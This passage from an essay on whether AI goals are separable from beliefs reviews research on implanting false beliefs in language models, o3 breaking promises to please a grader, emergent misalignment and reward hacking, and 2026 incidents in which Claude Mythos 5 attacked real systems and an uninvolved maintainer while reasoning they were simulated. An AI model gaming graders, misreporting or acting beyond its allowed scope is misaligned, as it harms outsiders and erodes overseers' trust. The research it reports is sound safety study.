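The theorem assumes that there is no penalty for reflecting. London and Mohseni also consider an agent that incurs a fixed penalty for each round of reflection, with each round bringing a smaller expected gain than the last. It should continue as long as the next round's expected gain exceeds the penalty. If three rounds would bring expected gains of 3, 1 and 0.4, and the penalty is 0.5 per round, it should stop after two.

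The arborist seems both to discover a new way to divide the orange and to get clearer about why she wanted it. One could object that she has learned only about her options, since she may have known all along that she wanted seeds and simply not thought of separating them from the rind. London and Mohseni argue that refinement is more than learning facts, partly because ordinary information can do harm when other people respond to it, whereas refinement tends to help even in conflicts. The arborist and the baker begin by thinking that whatever one gains the other must lose, and they learn through reflection that this is false. London and Mohseni acknowledge that refinement can't remove every conflict. In chess, for example, one player's gain remains the other's loss however finely the players distinguish their moves.

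London and Mohseni distinguish refinement, which makes commitments the agent already endorses more precise, from "transformative" experiences, which give people different values. The Refinement Reflection Principle helps to tell them apart. The arborist doesn't expect reflection to make dividing the orange seem better or worse overall. Gandhi, by contrast, knows in advance that the pill would raise his opinion of killing, so the theorem gives him no reason to take it. Similarly, it would give a maximiser no reason to take an ethics course that it foresaw would make it value paperclips less.

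The theorem therefore supports reflection without threatening the agent's goals. A paperclip maximiser could gain by getting clearer about what counts as a paperclip, and this would also help it if its ontology changed only by adding detail to its old categories. The theorem helps less when the old categories disappear, because the agent then has no current valuation to refine.

### Doing without final goals

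All these arguments assume that a rational agent has final goals. *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay in The Gradient, rejects that assumption. It argues that rational people organise their actions around practices, such as mathematics, friendship and art, in which means and ends are not really separate. The essay's formula is "promote x x-ingly". A good mathematician, for example, tries to do excellent mathematics rather than maximise the amount of it by any available means, and her work tends to lead to more excellent mathematics by other people.

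The essay also treats virtues like kindness as practices, and sketches how an agent devoted to one could make decisions. The agent gives each act one score for how kind it is and another for how much kindness it will lead the agent to show later. Both scores are capped, with a lower cap for later kindness, for example 3 rather than 10.

| Act | Kindness now | Later kindness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
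| Very kind | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Slightly less kind, but better for the future | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Cruel, but excellent for the future | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The agent will give up a little kindness now for more later, but it won't be cruel, however much future kindness that would bring.

The Gradient claims that agents that promote a value by acting on it are more stable than agents that maximise something. A government that tried to maximise democracy might set up a secret police force to find and kill democracy's enemies, and reward it for each enemy reported. The force could grow until it distorted the government's original aim. Promoting democracy democratically avoids this, because every part of the government has to meet the same standard as the whole. When acting kindly succeeds, it also tends to strengthen the habit of being kind.

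This is a plausible account of how many people live, and it counts against Separability. A mathematician's idea of good mathematics changes as she learns more mathematics, so her goal can't be stored separately from her knowledge. The account is less of a threat to the rest of the framework because, as the essay concedes in a footnote, such agents can still be described as maximising expected utility, though with an unnatural-looking utility function. The essay also offers no experiments to support its claim about stability. And a practice can sustain itself without being good, which the essay partly recognises when it says that some forms of "anti-excellence" can also spread. Members of a feuding clan, for example, promote vengeance vengefully, because each killing helps to ensure the next.

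In agents that have final goals, the pressure from good reasoning to change a goal depends mostly on the kind of goal.

| Kind of goal | Example | Norm that bears on it | How strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | Preferring copper clips to steel, steel to brass and brass to copper | Keep preferences consistent | Strongly, if the agent minds the losses, but the norm doesn't determine which consistent goal replaces it |
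| Defined in a discarded ontology | Controlling the movement of atoms, after adopting a theory without clearly defined atoms | Describe the world as accurately as possible | Strongly where the old terms no longer apply, because the agent has to reinterpret the goal; weakly where the new theory only adds detail |
| Dependent on false belief or ignorance | Pleasing a god who doesn't exist; always believing the worst of someone | Proportion belief to the evidence | Strongly for derived goals, which disappear; a final goal may survive with nothing to do, or at the expense of accurate beliefs |
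| Arbitrary but coherent | Constant indifference to pain on Tuesdays; maximising paperclips | Avoid arbitrary distinctions | Weakly, unless the agent already wants its goals not to be arbitrary |

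## What trained language models show about beliefs and goals

The paperclip maximiser is imaginary, so writers can make its goal as separate from its beliefs as they like. Developers of real large language models don't put knowledge and aims in different components. They train a neural network to predict enormous amounts of text, then to answer questions and carry out tasks, and every stage adjusts the same numbers, the network's weights. Researchers can still test Separability, at least roughly, by deliberately changing one thing and checking what else changes. In these experiments, a model's belief is a claim it treats as true in its answers and actions, and its goal is whatever its actions reliably promote, whether or not the model understands anything.

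### Teaching a model something false

The simplest experiment tries to change one belief and nothing else. Researchers choose a false claim and have a language model write thousands of documents that take it for granted. They then fine-tune the model under study, which means training it a little further, on these documents as if they were ordinary text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a typical set-up with 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). The false claims included bad tips for baking cakes, an invented fact about Roman concrete, and a report that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban they actually rejected.

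A model can repeat a claim without holding it deeply. *Believe It or Not* (2025) measured the depth of a belief by whether it affected answers to questions several logical steps away, survived direct challenges and the model's own scrutiny, and resembled the model's genuine knowledge inside the network. Beliefs instilled by fine-tuning on documents often passed these tests, but stating a claim in the model's instructions didn't produce a deep belief. Even with fine-tuning, claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile and had different internal representations from genuine knowledge.

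Before training, the model rated most of the documents as highly artificial, often nearly as artificial as documents that carried an explicit warning, but this did little to stop it from coming to believe them. A person who thought a stack of articles was fabricated wouldn't normally come to believe them, so this procedure is more like giving someone a pill that induces a belief than like presenting evidence. Framing did make a difference, though. When the training material included an instruction to pretend that a claim was true, the model didn't come to believe the most outlandish claims at all.

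Training on the false claim also led the model to rate fabricated documents on the topic as more realistic than the original model had. Sources that agree with what one already believes tend to look reliable, so one false belief can affect how a model judges further evidence. *Narrow Finetuning* found that training also biased the network's internal activity towards the implanted subject. Using fewer documents, or mixing in unrelated text, reduced this bias but also affected how well the model adopted the false claim. So researchers can change a model's belief about Roman concrete without giving it a new goal, but they may also make it more inclined to mention concrete.

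### Two accounts of what earns a reward

Implanted beliefs can help researchers identify a model's goals. A student who wants to please the examiner and one who wants to answer correctly will behave alike as long as the examiner marks correctly, so their choices won't reveal their goals. If both come to believe that the examiner rewards a certain mistake, their answers will start to differ.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applied this idea to OpenAI's o3. During o3's reinforcement learning, an automated grader scored its outputs to determine the reward. The researchers took saved versions of o3 from early and late in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They made two copies of each version and fine-tuned each copy on a different set of documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task,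 while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed.

Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
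| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that valued honesty for its own sake would have kept its promise whatever the grader rewarded. The late version's honesty depended largely on a belief about the grader, much as the craving for a fruit in Hume's example depends on a belief about the fruit. Højmark and colleagues don't claim to know whether the model pursued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

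This interpretation assumes that the documents changed what the models believed about the grader but not what they pursued. Training doesn't guarantee that, because documents about graders who reward task completion might simply make a model more inclined to complete tasks.

Several features of the experiment make this less likely. Both sets of documents mention honesty and task completion but differ in who prefers which, so a general enthusiasm for finishing tasks should affect both copies. The team also tested harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as o3's training went on. When the documents contrasted users with OpenAI's leadership instead, the models' responses changed comparatively little over the same training. The method also detected a tendency that researchers had deliberately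 trained into a different model, gpt-oss-120b. When they trained it to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

But the early version of o3 also broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents than it had before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets made honesty and promise-keeping more salient. If so, the documents changed more than the belief they were meant to change. Comparing the two copies cancels the side effects they share, but not those that differ between them. So the experiment requires only that the side effects be about equal, not that beliefs and goals be fully separable, and the results support that weaker assumption fairly well.

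The difference between changing a belief and changing a goal also matters for ordinary safety training. Suppose a model has the goal of getting the grader's approval, and developers penalise it whenever it misbehaves. The penalties may remove that goal, or they may only teach the model that the grader disapproves of this behaviour in this setting. The model would behave the same during training either way. A model might also recognise that an experiment is a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

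### From bad advice to bad characters

Training that seems to concern only facts can change a model's apparent goals. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) named this phenomenon in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected unrelated questions about 20% of the time, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

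Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect in smaller models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The medical case is especially relevant to epistemic norms because a model that learned to give incorrect answers about health also expressed harmful aims unrelated to health.

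Perhaps the training damaged the model's standards of evidence, and its values depended on those standards. A more popular explanation is that the model inferred a character. To predict human text, a language model has to represent many kinds of author, including careful doctors, ignorant but well-meaning amateurs, and people who enjoy doing harm. Fine-tuning on dangerous advice may make the model write like the kind of author who would give it, and express that author's other opinions too.

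The author might seem malicious rather than ignorant because a malicious author would give dangerous advice more often. If a well-meaning amateur gives it 30% of the time and a malicious author 90% of the time, each dangerous answer triples the odds of malice over ignorance.

Change in the odds after ten dangerous answers = 3^10 = 59,049

Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but it may have a similar effect. If so, the model's goals changed partly because it treated its training examples as evidence about whose words it was producing.

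The evidence mostly favours the inferred-character explanation. In a control experiment by Betley and colleagues, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was just as insecure, but it no longer suggested bad intentions, and the harmful answers to other questions largely disappeared. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of network activity associated with morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it in a normal model produced harmful answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour, whereas a model that had lost its standards of evidence would probably need more training.

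Also, if the model's standards were damaged, we would expect careless mistakes about history or chemistry rather than a wish to dominate people. A model that has learned to give wrong medical advice may not believe it, since it could be lying. A more direct test would implant the same medical errors through documents that present them as true. The harmful aims should appear in this model too if false beliefs cause them, but should be much rarer if the inferred character causes them, because an honest author with false beliefs would give the same bad advice.

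In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found similar effects in models that learned to cheat on programming tasks. Telling a model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable largely prevented wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to cheat. Højmark and colleagues caution that such instructions work only partially and can still lead to unwanted behaviour elsewhere.

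These results count against Separability in models of this kind, because training them to give certain answers can also change what they seem to pursue. But the change doesn't come from reasoning badly about evidence, and one sentence about why someone wants the insecure code can prevent most of it. Most of the altered models' answers also remained normal, so the models probably hadn't acquired a single new final goal.

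### A replica of the whole internet

A model's task can also affect how it treats evidence. Anthropic ran cybersecurity exercises in which its Claude models were told they had no internet access. A configuration error gave them access, and several took harmful actions against real outside systems. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

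Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly described incoming evidence as real in its reasoning only about 1% of the time. It attributed the evidence to the simulation 72% of the time and otherwise ignored whether it was real.

The comparison is a little unfair. The copies had to answer a direct question, and they hadn't seen the instructions, which were a good reason to expect a simulation. Suppose those instructions justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each later sign was twice as likely on the real internet. After seven independent signs, reality would be slightly more likely:

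Odds of simulation to reality = 99 / 2^7 ≈ 0.77

A strong initial expectation can explain why the model dismissed the first few signs, but it doesn't easily explain why the model kept dismissing them for hundreds of actions.

The signs may not have been independent, because a sufficiently elaborate simulation would produce all of them. In another of the incidents, an unreleased Claude model concluded after long deliberation that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. A perfect replica would produce the same evidence as the real internet, so the main reason to reject that hypothesis, like the hypothesis that emeralds are grue, is its low prior probability. When researchers later challenged the model about its reasoning, it always admitted at least some bias.

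Anthropic then replayed the Mythos 5 incident with altered evidence. At one decision point, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model noted in its reasoning that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays. Only telling the model outright that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of replays.

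The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it targeted a software project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise.

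Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated that case in a simulation. They added information to the model's summary of its earlier work indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 additions. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

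Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary incompetence should also produce some mistakes in the other direction. If their interpretation is right, the model broke Douglas's rule that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may not serve as evidence themselves.

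It is less clear that the biased conclusion caused the attacks. An agent that cared only about its task would continue whether or not the target was real, so its beliefs and goal could be fully separate. But such an agent would have no need to convince itself that nobody would be hurt. The model may have given some weight to other people, or training may have taught it to produce acceptable-looking reasons regardless of what determined its actions. Anthropic originally reported that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but later said it shouldn't have drawn such a strong conclusion from what the models wrote.

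Momentum probably also played a part. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems the exercise covered, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier. The unreleased model also behaved much better when its instructions allowed it to abandon a broken exercise without penalty. It always did so within four steps of losing its original target. This suggests that pressure to finish the task, rather than hostility towards anyone, caused much of the behaviour.

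These incidents are better evidence against Separability than against Difference. Calling the reasoning biased means that the evidence supported one conclusion while the task favoured another, and this claim requires distinguishing the role of beliefs from that of goals. But a model that gives one answer when questioned and acts on another during a task may not have a single set of beliefs that an engineer could separate from its goals.

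### Sheepdogs and chess programs

Heylighen argues that this kind of entanglement is normal in evolved minds. A living cell has to keep renewing its parts, so even its membrane lets some molecules in and keeps others out. A bacterium changes direction when it senses food becoming scarcer. Natural selection later produced eyes, brains and learning, and kept whatever helped organisms survive, so knowledge and values evolved together for the same purpose. Eyes pick out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignore the background, and a foul taste is partly a prediction that the food will make the animal ill.

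However, two things with a shared history can still be separable. Herding dogs and livestock-guarding dogs have almost the same ancestry, and both are good at keeping track of sheep. Herding dogs stalk and chase the sheep, while guarding dogs live peacefully among them. Breeders greatly changed what the dogs wanted to do without ruining their ability to perceive sheep.

Heylighen attributes only "acquired preferences" to language models because, unlike organisms, they don't have to keep themselves alive. He still expects those preferences to steer every step of their reasoning towards ethical answers, because most published writing respects ordinary morality. On his account, there is zero probability that a model designing a paperclip factory would suggest using people as raw material.

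The 2026 incidents make this hard to accept as a general claim about language models. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an uninvolved outsider in 60% of samples. Two of the models never did, and Anthropic's later models rarely or never did, though those later models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested. Predicting human text is only the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning then rewards success at tasks, and o3 became more responsive to the grader's preferences during that stage. So Heylighen's reasoning about selection may well apply to trained systems, but it predicts values that suit the training process, and those needn't be humane.

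Heylighen argues that an agent with a single goal would face too many possibilities, using chess as an example. A player with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30^60 sequences, or about 4 × 10^88. But DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned which positions were promising from only the rules and the results of games against itself. It learned all the rules of thumb it needed with winning as its only goal. Heylighen would reply that the real world is much more open-ended than chess and that such rules don't transfer easily. That may be true, but an agent can need many rules of thumb and still need only one final goal.

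The experiments also cover only one broad kind of system, a network that learned from human text and then from rewards. Since the orthogonality thesis is about possible agents, no number of language models with entangled beliefs and goals can refute it. Even in language models, goals are partly separable from knowledge. A user can ask the same model to maximize a simulated factory's paperclip output and then to minimize it, and the model can use the same knowledge of wire both times. A user can't so easily replace the model's honesty, caution or persistence, which are the traits that changed or failed in these experiments. A traditional chess program is more cleanly divided, because a programmer can rewrite how it scores positions without touching the rules. That program can only play chess, but this isn't evidence that a more capable agent couldn't have the same design.
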